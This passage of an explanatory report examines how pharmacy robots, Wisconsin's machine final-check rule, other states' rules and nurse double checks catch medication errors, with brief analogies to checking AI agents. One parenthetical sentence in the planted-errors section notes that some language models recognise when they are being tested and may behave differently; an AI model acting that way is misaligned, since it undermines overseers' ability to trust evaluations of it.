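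Weighing is a good way to check how much liquid went in, but 10 ml of the wrong drug would usually pass because most injectable solutions weigh about the same as water. Weighing is also less reliable for very small doses. For a 0.2 ml dose, a 5% tolerance is about 0.01 g, and a single stray drop of water weighs several times that.

The stage at which the robot weighs the medicine also matters. In the Pennsylvania case, the newborn's syringe held vancomycin at the wrong concentration. Weighing each ingredient as it was added might have revealed the error, but weighing the finished syringe probably would not have, because a strong solution and a weak one weigh nearly the same.

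Cameras can check some things that a scale can't. Software can compare a picture of the vial with a stored image of the right product, which may expose a vial that someone loaded under the wrong name. A photograph of the filled syringe can show the plunger's position, and a pharmacist can review the pictures later. The picture of the vial shows only the outside, so it can't confirm that the manufacturer put the right drug in.

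A scale, unlike a second barcode scanner, isn't affected by a wrong label. It also measures what the robot produced, while a barcode scan checks only what the robot was supposed to use. Software can check an AI agent's work in a similar way by reading a record back after the agent has changed it, instead of only inspecting the request.

Published data on the errors of mixing robots can be sparse. *Application of Intelligent Intravenous Drug Dispensing Robot in Clinical Nursing* compared a robot with manual mixing over six months. People made about ten errors a month, and the robot made "several" in total. We can't compare these figures fairly without knowing how many infusions each prepared. The causes are more informative, since most of the robot's errors came from staff entering the wrong number of drugs on the settings page or from faulty vials that ruined a finished infusion.

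The Beijing robot spent two years in hospital testing before commercial trials began in 2025. Wang and Zhang report that it needs over 80% fewer staff and works three to five times faster than people, but they give no error rate. For each new medicine, someone must first enter its container type, dosage, compatibility and handling instructions. The manufacturer hopes to add software by the end of 2026 that adjusts to variations in containers. Its founder says a pharmacist would still have to approve any handling plan the software generates.

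### Queue's robotic pharmacy

On June 30, 2026, a California startup called Queue announced what it calls the first fully autonomous pharmacy. Demaitre's *Queue raises funding to build fully autonomous pharmacy* (2026) describes a machine that takes in sealed wholesale bottles of pills and fills a 60-pill vial every 30 seconds, without a pharmacist on site. Customers show a QR code on their phones. The machine stocks 250 or 280 common medicines, depending on the report. Queue had a working prototype in the field and a national pharmacy chain as a customer. The company expected a wide rollout to begin around January 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Queue raises $12.6M to launch ‘fully robotic pharmacy’ kiosk* (2026).

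"Fully autonomous" describes how Queue fills the vial, and people still do other parts of the work. A technician restocks the machine when its software predicts that a medicine will run low. PYMNTS's *First Fully Robotic Pharmacy Fills a Prescription in Under 60 Seconds* reports that pharmacists still review drug interactions, counsel patients and handle any prescription that needs clinical judgement. Queue therefore automates the identity check but leaves people to judge whether a prescription is appropriate.

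According to Fierce Healthcare's *Startup Queue lands $12.6M to launch autonomous robotic pharmacy kiosks*, the machine uses computer vision to match every pill to its national drug code and to the prescription. If this works, checking the medicine itself protects against loading errors better than trusting the label on the bottle. Tablets sold in the United States generally carry an identifying imprint, but two strengths of a drug may differ by only a stamped number, and a pill can be chipped or land face down. If the same vision model both selects and verifies the pill, there is also a risk of common-cause failure, since one misreading could defeat both steps.

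The Next Web's *Queue raises $12.6M for a pharmacy that runs without a pharmacist* (2026) notes that much of the United States requires a licensed pharmacist to make the final check. Wisconsin has a test for letting a machine do it. PYMNTS reports that Queue had not disclosed which rules its prototype operates under, and that a wide rollout would need clearance from each state's pharmacy board. Some regulators are moving toward allowing such systems. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Shared Services, Remote Pharmacy Functions, and Automated Distribution Systems* (2026) proposes new rules on automated pharmacy systems and electronic product verification. In Estonia, Grab2Go won approval for automated pharmacies that dispense prescription medicines, after two and a half years of regulatory obstacles. Tech.eu's *Estonia approves 24/7 robotic pharmacies, paving the way for a European first* (2026)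 reports that the company plans to open them commercially in March 2027.

The coverage of Queue's launch includes figures for speed and cost but none for errors. Josh Liu, the company's chief technology officer, stated a goal for accuracy, telling Demaitre that it "has to be 100% end to end".

Useful evidence wouldn't take long to produce. At the Brigham, 0.75% of doses had an error that the pharmacist missed. Filling 400 vials without an error would show that Queue's machine does better than that, if the two sets of errors were comparable. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, Queue would need to fill 30,000 vials in a row without an error, ideally from many different bottles. At 30 seconds a vial, that would take 250 hours. Checking all 1.8 million pills by an independent method would take much longer, but Queue could do it without involving any patients.

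## Wisconsin's test for letting a machine make the final check

Wisconsin lets a machine make part of the final check on hospital medicines if the machine first passes a test. To pass, it must check at least 2,500 products with at least 99.8% accuracy, while a pharmacist rechecks every one. Because the rule states the sample size and the pass mark, anyone can calculate that a pass proves less than the 99.8% suggests.

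### From a pilot to a rule

Wisconsin's rules used to reserve the final check for a pharmacist or a supervised intern. In 2016 the state's Pharmacy Examining Board waived that requirement for pharmacies that joined its pilots. One pilot let a machine make the check, and others let a technician check another technician's work. The board's *Automated Technology Final Check Pilot Program Information* (2016) set the machine pilot to run from October 2016 for up to three years. The pilot's stated aim was to free pharmacists for other patient care without cutting their numbers.

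The Board started on a permanent rule well before the pilot ended, and the governor approved the first step in September 2017, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Scope Statement SS 095-17* (2017). The legislature was still reviewing the rule when the pilot reached the three-year limit set by state law. The Board issued an emergency rule for the interim because pharmacies would otherwise have to stop using the machines, according to the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Order of the Pharmacy Examining Board Adopting Emergency Rules* (2019). The permanent rule followed in early 2020 and is now Phar 7.55 of the state's administrative code. The companion rule for technicians, now Phar 7.14, took effect on March 1, 2020, according to the Wisconsin Legislature (2020).

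Each pharmacy in the pilot had to complete the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Automated Technology Final Check Pilot Program Report* (2016) every year, giving the number of doses the machine checked, the number a pharmacist audited, the errors found before and after the medicine left the pharmacy, and the errors that harmed a patient. These counts should have provided good evidence, but the Board's *Report to the Legislature* on the machine rule includes none of them. It only describes the rule as a way for machines to make the check safely.

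The public record on technicians is a little fuller. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Report to the Legislature* on that rule summarises testimony from Froedtert Hospital that its own study found the same level of safety and faster processing. A pharmacy in Boscobel reported 26% more pharmacist interventions with patients, a category that included renting out breathing machines and fitting diabetic footwear. The increase supports the claim that pharmacists gained time, but it isn't evidence about errors.

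### What the machine may check

The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's emergency rule, *Automated technology product verification*, limits the machine to checking the drug, strength, formulation and expiry date. A pharmacist must still review whether the order suits the patient. Queue's kiosk divides the work the same way.

Other conditions address known weaknesses of scanners. The machine must read barcodes or another machine-readable code, and the medicine must be in the manufacturer's original package or in one that a pharmacist has made sure is correctly labelled. The packaging condition makes a pharmacist responsible for the labels on anything the pharmacy repackages, though a scanner could still approve a mislabelled drug. A named pharmacist must also sign for the machine's operation and results. Under the pilot's terms, each machine check counted as a task this pharmacist had delegated.

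The machine must be inside a licensed pharmacy, and someone authorised to give medicines at the institution must give the dose. This last condition excludes ordinary community pharmacies and would also exclude a kiosk that dispenses a vial directly to a customer. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores, a trade group, asked the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board to drop this condition. The Board refused because the pilot had not included community pharmacies, and because patients there don't have a health professional who would recognise a wrong product.

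The first reason is sound. The second is weaker than it looks, because nurses caught only about a third of dispensing errors in the older research that Poon and colleagues cite, though that is still better than catching none. When the Board let technicians make the check in community pharmacies, it required the label to describe the medicine so that the patient, in place of a nurse, can compare the description with what is in the bottle.

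### What a pass proves

An accuracy of 99.8% allows two errors per thousand, so a machine can make five errors in 2,500 checks and pass. Five errors would be an observed rate of 0.2%, but the true rate could be higher if the machine was lucky. A machine with a true error rate of 0.42% would make five errors or fewer about 5% of the time. That makes 0.42%, or about one in 240, the 95% upper bound for a machine that only just passes. (The 3/n rule is the same calculation for a test with no errors.)

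If each check goes wrong independently with probability p, the average number of errors in 2,500 checks is 2,500 × p. A machine with a true error rate of 0.2%, exactly at the limit, would make five errors on average and would pass, with five or fewer, about 62% of the time. Some machines with higher error rates also have a fairly good chance of passing. The table gives the chances of passing the machine test and the technician test, which requires only 500 checks and so allows one error.

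| True error rate | Machine passes (at most 5 errors in 2,500) | Technician passes (at most 1 error in 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 91% |
| 0.2% | 62% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 24% | 56% |
| 0.4% | 7% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 29% |

The machine test is reasonably good at rejecting machines that make twice as many errors as the limit. The technician test is much weaker, because a technician who makes one error in 500 checks could have a true error rate of nearly 1%. The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Community Tech-Check-Tech Pilot Program Information* had required 1,000 checks, and the Board halved that number for community technicians when it wrote the permanent rule. Walgreens and the chain drug stores' association also wanted the 99.8% accuracy requirement removed, but the Board kept it, saying it was necessary for public safety.

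To show with 95% confidence that a machine's error rate is below 0.2%, the Board would have to allow at most one error in 2,500 checks. But a machine with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail that test about 71% of the time. A larger sample would better distinguish the two rates. With 10,000 checks and a limit of 12 errors, a machine at 0.2% would pass only 4% of the time and one at 0.1% would pass 79% of the time. At ten seconds a check, this would take a pharmacist about 28 hours instead of seven.

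All of these figures assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. If the machine has the wrong code on file for one product, it will get every package of that product wrong and may get everything else right. The test will reveal this only if that product comes up. Technicians must spread their 500 checks over at least five days, but the machine's test has no such requirement. The Brigham dispensed about 16,000 doses a day, so a hospital of that size could finish the machine's test in four hours without checking a drug it uses once a week.

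The result also depends on how many errors the auditing pharmacist catches. The Brigham's pharmacists missed about a fifth of the technicians' errors. If the auditor also misses a fifth, and the machine makes six errors, there is about a 74% chance that she will find five or fewer and the machine will pass.

### A checker that approves everything

A more basic problem with the pass mark is that a machine could meet it without catching a single error. If 0.2% of the packages that reach the machine are wrong, or five in 2,500, a machine that approved everything would be right about the other 2,495, score 99.8% and pass.

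Overall accuracy depends on three quantities. Let b be the share of packages that are wrong, d the share of wrong packages that the checker catches, and f the share of correct packages that it rejects. Then:

accuracy = 1 − b(1 − d) − (1 − b)f

The middle term counts false acceptances, in which the checker passes a wrong item, and the last counts false alarms. When b is 0.2%, a checker that catches every error scores only 0.2 percentage points more than one that catches none, and false alarms can easily outweigh that difference. A machine that catches every wrong package but rejects 0.3% of the correct ones scores 99.7% and fails. The rule doesn't define accuracy, so a pharmacy could perhaps leave out false alarms. That machine would then pass, but one that approves everything would still pass too.

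The score therefore depends heavily on how well staff filled the packages. Before the Brigham had scanners, 0.37% of doses got past its pharmacists despite being expired or having the wrong drug, strength or form, the same errors that Wisconsin's machine checks for. That is about nine errors in 2,500. Those pharmacists caught about four in five errors of all kinds, but they would usually have failed the test because the technicians whose work they checked made so many mistakes. A checker that did nothing could easily score better in a pharmacy with a good picking robot.

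Real error rates can be low enough for this to matter. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* cites a study of several community pharmacies in which 278 of 109,558 prescriptions (0.25%) had the wrong drug, strength or label. If technicians' work contained errors at that rate, a colleague who approved everything would pass the 500-check test about 64% of the time. The rate of errors a technician could find could be lower, because the 0.25% includes label errors, which Wisconsin's technicians don't check, or higher, if the researchers counted errors only after a pharmacist had corrected some.

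A machine is more likely to have a narrow fault than to approve everything. For example, its drug file might list two strengths of a tablet under one entry, so that the machine accepts either. It would work normally on almost every package but miss every mix-up between those two strengths. The fault would not affect the test score unless staff happened to make that mix-up during the test.

A score of 99.8% still means that few wrong packages will leave the pharmacy if its filling stays as accurate as it was during the test. But a hospital needs its final check most when the filling goes wrong, for example when someone loads a robot with the wrong drug, and the score may be almost useless for predicting how the machine would perform then.

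### Planted errors

The remedy is to give the checker known errors and count how many it catches. This measures d directly, even when errors are rare in normal work.

The first draft of the technician rule, the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Proposed Order of the Pharmacy Examining Board Adopting Rules*, would have required a pharmacist to plant at least two wrong drugs, two wrong doses and two wrong dosage forms among the 500 products, plus two omitted medicines where the pharmacy packed several drugs together. A technician who approved everything would miss at least six errors, score no more than 98.8% and fail, because the test allows only one error.

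Six planted errors can expose a technician who isn't checking, but they are too few to measure how well a technician checks. A technician who normally catches 79% of errors, like the Brigham's pharmacists, would catch at least five of the six about 63% of the time. Even catching all six is consistent with a true detection rate of 61%. To show a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, a technician would have to catch about 300 planted errors without missing any, and that would be a lot to plant in a working pharmacy's stock.

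The state's pharmacy society and Walgreens asked the Board to drop the planted errors from the test. Walgreens called simulated errors in training a safer alternative, presumably because a planted error could reach a patient. The draft guarded against this by requiring the pharmacist to remove the planted errors before delivery and to audit every product. The Board still agreed to the change, and Wisconsin now requires simulated errors in technicians' training but not in the test.

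This removes a small risk to patients but brings back the flaw in the test. Training can show that someone can spot a wrong strength when they expect one, but it is weaker evidence that they will spot one in the four-hundredth box on a busy afternoon, after 399 correct ones.

The case for planting errors is stronger for machines, and the safety objection is weaker. A barcode checker doesn't become more alert when it is being tested, so a pharmacist can run a few hundred wrong packages through it on a bench and keep them away from patients entirely. She can choose products with similar names, neighbouring strengths and expired dates, and include the drugs the hospital rarely uses. Neither the March 2019 draft of the machine rule nor the emergency rule required this. (An AI system that checks another's work can take the same kind of test, though some language models can recognise that they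 are being tested and may behave differently.)

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the machine as it was on the day of the test. Wisconsin requires a hospital to repeat the validation whenever the software is upgraded, a part that affects accuracy is replaced, or such a part is serviced outside the manufacturer's normal maintenance schedule. The hospital must keep the dates of all upgrades for five years, so an inspector can compare them with the dates of the tests.

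Repeating the test takes about seven hours of a pharmacist's time, at ten seconds a check. That is manageable for a yearly upgrade but tiresome for a monthly one, and a hospital might put off a useful fix to avoid retesting. The rule also doesn't mention the drug file that links each barcode to a product. Staff have to update that file whenever the hospital starts buying a new product, and one wrong entry can make a machine accept the wrong drug even if its software hasn't changed.

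AI agents change in more ways than this. A developer can replace the language model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a new tool, and any of these changes could alter what the agent does with the same request. A developer who followed Wisconsin's approach would have to decide which changes require a new test. The test would also need to be automated, because the results of a pharmacist's day of rechecking could be out of date almost as soon as the day ended.

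Wisconsin's machine rule requires no further audits if nothing changes. For technicians, however, a pharmacist must audit at least 5% of each technician's checks and review the previous year's accuracy every quarter. A technician who falls below 99.8%, or who hasn't made any checks for six months, must take the test again. It makes sense to worry more about people, because they get tired and forget things, but scanners get dirty and the packages that reach them change.

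### What other states require

When Wisconsin adopted its rule, Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota did not let machines verify the product, according to the Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board. Iowa allowed it if the system scanned barcodes and staff only had to add a patient label to a product already in stock. The states below allow it in some form, but their tests for it differ greatly.

| Rule | Before the check is handed over | Pass mark | Afterwards |
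|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, machines | 2,500 checks, all audited | 99.8% | New test after an upgrade or relevant repair |
| Wisconsin, technicians | 500 checks over at least five days, all audited | 99.8% | At least 5% audited, with a quarterly review |
| Ohio | 45 days with a pharmacist verifying everything | 99.985% | At least 5% reviewed |
| Texas, dispensing systems | Pharmacy tests the system | None stated | Test every 12 months and after any change; monthly if no pharmacist checks the final product |
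| Louisiana, hospitals | Pharmacist validates the system | None stated | Pharmacist's review at least every 90 days |

Louisiana's rule, adopted in December 2024, is the most recent. The Louisiana Board of Pharmacy's *Automated Medication Systems* (2024) allows the pharmacist in charge of a hospital pharmacy to stop manual checks of products that staff selected with electronic verification. She remains accountable for accuracy, but the rule lets her decide how many products to test and how many errors are too many.

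In May 2018, the Texas State Board of Pharmacy voted to let automated checking devices perform the final check, according to NACDS (2018), the chain drug stores' association. The board's *Operational Standards* (2017) required pharmacies to test dispensing systems every six months, and its *Operational Standards* (2023) require a test every twelve. Both editions require monthly tests for systems whose output no pharmacist inspects. Both also require a test after any upgrade or change, which is broader than Wisconsin's requirement and could well cover changes to the drug file.

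If a Texas pharmacy doesn't have a pharmacist inspect the finished prescription, it must check what goes into the machine instead. A pharmacist verifies any bulk stock and the data entry for each new prescription, and an electronic check matches the label to the container. Every step from the pharmacist's release of the order to the labelled package must be automatic. This puts the pharmacist at loading and data entry, where robots are most vulnerable. Separate checking devices also need a monthly test, and only a pharmacist can clear an error that the device flags.

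Ohio's pass mark is by far the strictest. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Automated pharmacy systems* allows 1.5 errors per 10,000 prescriptions, about a thirteenth of Wisconsin's rate, unless the state's pharmacy board approves another rate. The board also inspects each system and approves it for one site only. The test lasts 45 days regardless of how many prescriptions the pharmacy fills, so it provides stronger evidence at busier pharmacies. A robot that fills 3,000 prescriptions a day would complete 135,000 and be allowed 20 errors. One that fills 100 a day would complete 4,500 and be allowed none, but even a perfect record would only show that its error rate was probably below 0.07%. The rule was due for its five-year review in June 2026, and the board has proposed new rules on automated systems this year.

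Base rates are less of a problem in Ohio because the test covers the whole system, including the filling, so a high score reflects how rarely the system fills a prescription wrongly. When only the checker is tested, it can score well just because other people filled the prescriptions carefully.

Ohio also requires a pharmacist to return immediately to verifying everything if the machine selects a wrong drug, until the pharmacy has found and fixed the cause and can document that the errors have stopped. This is sensible for a machine that repeats its mistakes, because one wrong drug may be a sign of a fault that affects many more prescriptions. But someone has to notice the first error. If a pharmacist reviews 5% of prescriptions, a machine that keeps making the same error will send out an average of 19 wrong ones before the pharmacist looks at one.

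## Double checks by two nurses in a children's hospital

Wisconsin lets a machine check some medicines in the pharmacy, but on the ward many hospitals still ask a second nurse to check a dose before the first one gives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. It is now routine in England. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the policies of 82 NHS hospital trusts. All 82 required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as morphine, and 78% required one for every medicine given to a child.

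A double check is independent if the second nurse verifies the dose without knowing what the first one found, and primed if she already knows. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now expects to see 5 units and may misread the syringe as holding 5 even if it holds 50.

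### What the observers saw in Sydney

In 2016, Westbrook's team studied double checks in a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital's policy required an independent double check for most medicines and used a flow chart to explain what each nurse should do.

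The observers recorded a check as independent only if the two nurses completed every visible step without sharing information. These steps included comparing the medicine with the patient's chart and checking the amount in the syringe and the finished dose. They recorded a check as primed if one nurse told the other what to expect at any step, and as incomplete if the nurses skipped a step. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the charts to find errors, and rated how much harm each error could have done.

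| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
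| Odds ratio for a more severe error (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the double check. The error rates look alarming because they include any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors, and a single dose could have several errors.

Double checks required by policy made no detectable difference to the number or severity of errors. There were fewer errors when nurses chose to ask for a double check, mainly because there were fewer wrong doses. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, so perhaps they asked when they were unsure, and a colleague pays more attention to a real question. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, but nurses who ask for a check the policy doesn't require may also be more careful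 in ways that nobody recorded.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day.

### Why independent checks remain untested on the ward

The Sydney study is fairly good evidence about primed checks, but it can't show whether independent ones work. The observers saw only 43 independent checks, too few to analyse separately, so the researchers pooled them with the primed checks. Among the doses that required a double check, 36 were checked independently, about 1% of the pool. If all 36 had been free of errors, the pool's error rate would have fallen by less than one error per 100 doses.

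The comparison group was also small, with 231 doses, some of which had a partial check. The interval around the odds ratio runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase, so even primed checks may have a modest benefit.

Many nurses probably don't think independence matters, which may be why they so rarely did what the policy asked. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a double check, and three quarters preferred to do the check together. Policies may not help much either. Of the 82 English policies that Halligan and colleagues read, 63% required independence, but only 26% explained how to do the check or why independence was important. One hospital's medication safety officer told the researchers that nurses probably ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

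But the Sydney hospital did explain it, and its nurses still primed each other more than 90% of the time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists practical obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and having no colleague free to help. Independent checking may take more time than nurses on a busy ward have.

### Weak evidence or no effect

Before the Sydney study, there was little good evidence on whether double checks reduce errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019), a review that Westbrook co-wrote, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three measured how often nurses double-checked, not whether it helped. In another, which observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check.

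The third was a simulation by Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*. They gave 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses a simulated patient, a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Only 9% of the single-check group noticed the wrong dose, compared with 33% of the double-check group. For the wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. With so few pairs, the true effect could range from negligible to very large, and the review recorded no significant association. The groups also used different drugs. The double-check group had insulin and the single-check group had a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin.

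In one of the weaker studies, a trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records for errors by nurses who didn't double-check. Since people report only a small share of their errors, this method could make double-checking look effective even if it prevented no errors.

The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three Australian geriatric wards. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reports that using one nurse would have saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. The wards therefore spent about 20 hours for each recorded error they avoided. The true figure was probably lower, because the trial relied partly on incident reports and must have missed many errors. Error rates also fell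 on all three wards during the trial, whether one nurse or two checked the doses, so something else was changing as well.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. ISMP objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It argued that weak studies can't show that a practice fails, and that most of the reviewed studies had tested checks on all sorts of medicines, often without separating independent checks from primed ones. ISMP recommends independent checks only for a small number of dangerous drugs, and hardly any studies had tested them on those drugs.

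That objection is sound, although the review had claimed only that evidence for double checks was lacking, not that they don't work. The two sides mostly disagree about what hospitals should do until there is better evidence.

ISMP also argued that all seven studies comparing the two methods found fewer errors with double checks. If double checks did nothing and each study was equally likely to come out either way, all seven would favour double checks once in 128 times. But two of the seven don't really support the claim. One collected nine error reports in 14 months. Koyama and colleagues attribute four to the double-check period and five to the single-check period, while Alsulami and colleagues report the reverse. In the other study, at 12 rural American hospitals, nine of ten errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 when they didn't. Five or more favourable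 results out of seven would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

### The arithmetic of a second check

If the first checker misses a share m₁ of errors, and the second misses a share m₂ of the errors that the first one missed, the share that gets past both is:

remaining errors = m₁ × m₂

Suppose the first checker misses 21% of errors, as the Brigham's pharmacists did. An equally good and fully independent second checker would miss 21% of those, leaving 4.4% of the original errors (0.21 × 0.21). If the second checker instead catches half of what the first one missed, 10.5% remain (0.21 × 0.5), more than twice as many.

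ISMP uses a more optimistic example, in which it assumes that a double check catches 95% of errors and cuts an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Two of the studies it lists did find 95%, but one in anaesthesia found 58%, which would leave an error rate of 4.2%. Douglass and colleagues found that double checks caught 33% of wrong doses, which would leave an error rate of 6.7%.

A second checker tends to do worse on the errors the first checker missed because they are often the hard ones. ISMP separates random slips, such as a miscalculation, from errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label. Two people rarely make the same slip, but a confusing label can mislead both of them even if they work independently.

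Suppose that 9% of errors are invisible to every checker and that each checker misses 13% of the rest. One checker still misses about 21% overall, so testing checkers individually would give the same result as if their misses were independent. The results would differ only when a hospital adds more checkers.

| Number of checkers | Errors remaining if checks are independent | Errors remaining if 9% are invisible to everyone |
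|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 9.2% |

In the right-hand column, the third checker makes very little difference, and adding more checkers (or language models that read the same label) could not bring the figure below 9%. The hospital would do better to fix the label than to add checkers.

The formula also assumes that the first checker is as careful as she would be alone. If both nurses relax because they rely on each other, and each independently misses 46% of errors, together they would miss 21%, the same as one careful nurse working alone.

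### A trial that enforced independence

Westbrook's team tested independent checks in a randomised simulation published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through medication sets with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes doing an independent double check. The table compares the share of errors they caught with the share the formula gives for two equally good, fully independent checkers.

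| Nurses' experience | One nurse | Two nurses, predicted | Two nurses, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |

The results for experienced nurses were close to the prediction. For less experienced nurses, adding a second nurse brought no improvement, and the small decline could easily be due to chance. These nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. The researchers interpret this as social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a shared task.

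Westbrook's article states the result more starkly: nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse's individual performance, since the pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did. The independent checks also took about five minutes longer per medication set, and the nurses told the researchers that these checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

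### What makes two checkers miss the same error

Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. This helps to explain why priming is harmful. If a nurse compares the syringe with what her colleague just said instead of with the order, she may have only one source, because the colleague's mistake can be in both the syringe and the colleague's words. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

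Relying on a colleague can lead to errors even if nobody reveals an answer. The Children's Hospital Association's *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (2021) suggests that the first nurse is more likely to make an error when she knows a second will check her work. Some of the errors the second nurse catches would then be ones that her checking had indirectly caused. Seniority makes the problem worse, because a junior nurse may not want to contradict a senior one. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some first nurses suspected an error, but their partners talked them out of it.

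People also tend to rely too heavily on machines, which is known as automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed a response. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time, although the instruments showed the event plainly. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. A person who checks a machine's work is therefore likely to be least reliable at catching the errors the machine misses, and those are the only errors the check is needed for.

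Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, because people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

The rarity of errors affects second checkers more than first ones, because a good first check leaves fewer errors to find. At the Brigham, about one dose in 28 was wrong before the pharmacist's check and one in 130 afterwards. If that rarity raised a second checker's miss rate from 21% to 30%, the two checkers together would miss 6.3% of errors instead of 4.4%. Experiments with planted errors may also overstate how well both first and second checkers perform. Westbrook's simulation had 640 errors in 1,160 doses,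 and dangerous errors are much less common on a ward.

### Where a second check is worth having

ISMP advises using few double checks and putting them where nothing else would catch the error. A barcode scanner is better than a double check at confirming the drug and the patient, but it may not detect that a nurse has programmed an infusion pump wrongly or connected it to the wrong line. ISMP gives the example of a hospital where the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all calculate a cancer patient's body surface area, while nobody checks that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle. Moving one of those checks to the treatment day would cover that gap without adding another check.

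Telling the checker exactly what to look for also helps. In a Canadian simulation that Alsulami and colleagues describe, ten nurses checked infusion pumps using an old checklist and a new one that specifically asked about the patient's identity. They caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors with the old checklist and 16 of 20 with the new one. The new checklist made no significant difference to how well they caught errors in programming the pump.

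*Medical error in neonatal units*, a recent survey of Italian units, appears to contradict the advice to check selectively. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units that double-checked nothing did not report significantly more errors than units that double-checked everything. If more checking prevented errors on that scale, the units that checked nothing should have reported the most errors. A more likely explanation is that some units were more willing to report errors than others.

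Current NHS advice is close to ISMP's. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes*, last revised in February 2026, accepts that a second check at every step isn't practical. It suggests that one may be worthwhile for complex or high-risk medicines and routes, for any calculation, for work by new or inexperienced staff, and whenever a staff member feels it would help. The Sydney results support optional checks of this last kind. The 2026 simulation weakens the case for checking new staff's work, because the less experienced nurses gained nothing from a second check, although they might gain more from a more experienced partner. Someone working alone can check twice, with a gap between the checks. ISMP says such delayed self-checks have proven valuable, but that people are better at finding other people's errors than their own.

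Some hospitals have gone further and dropped mandatory double checks. Westbrook describes an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. The unit followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring, but serious medication errors are rare enough that a small increase could go unnoticed even in a group of that size.

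ISRCTN (2026), a registry of clinical studies, lists a study at three NHS trusts in England, due to run from September 2026 to April 2028, that will make single checks the default in six clinical services. According to the registry entry, double-checking costs the NHS between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year. The study's protocol, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026), still allows new and temporary nurses to ask a colleague about one difficult element, such as a calculation, but they prepare and check the dose themselves. Observers will count errors before and after the change. The study has no control group, so it can't establish that single checks are as safe as double checks, but the researchers intend to use it to prepare a randomised trial that could.

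## A fatal override of a dispensing cabinet in Nashville

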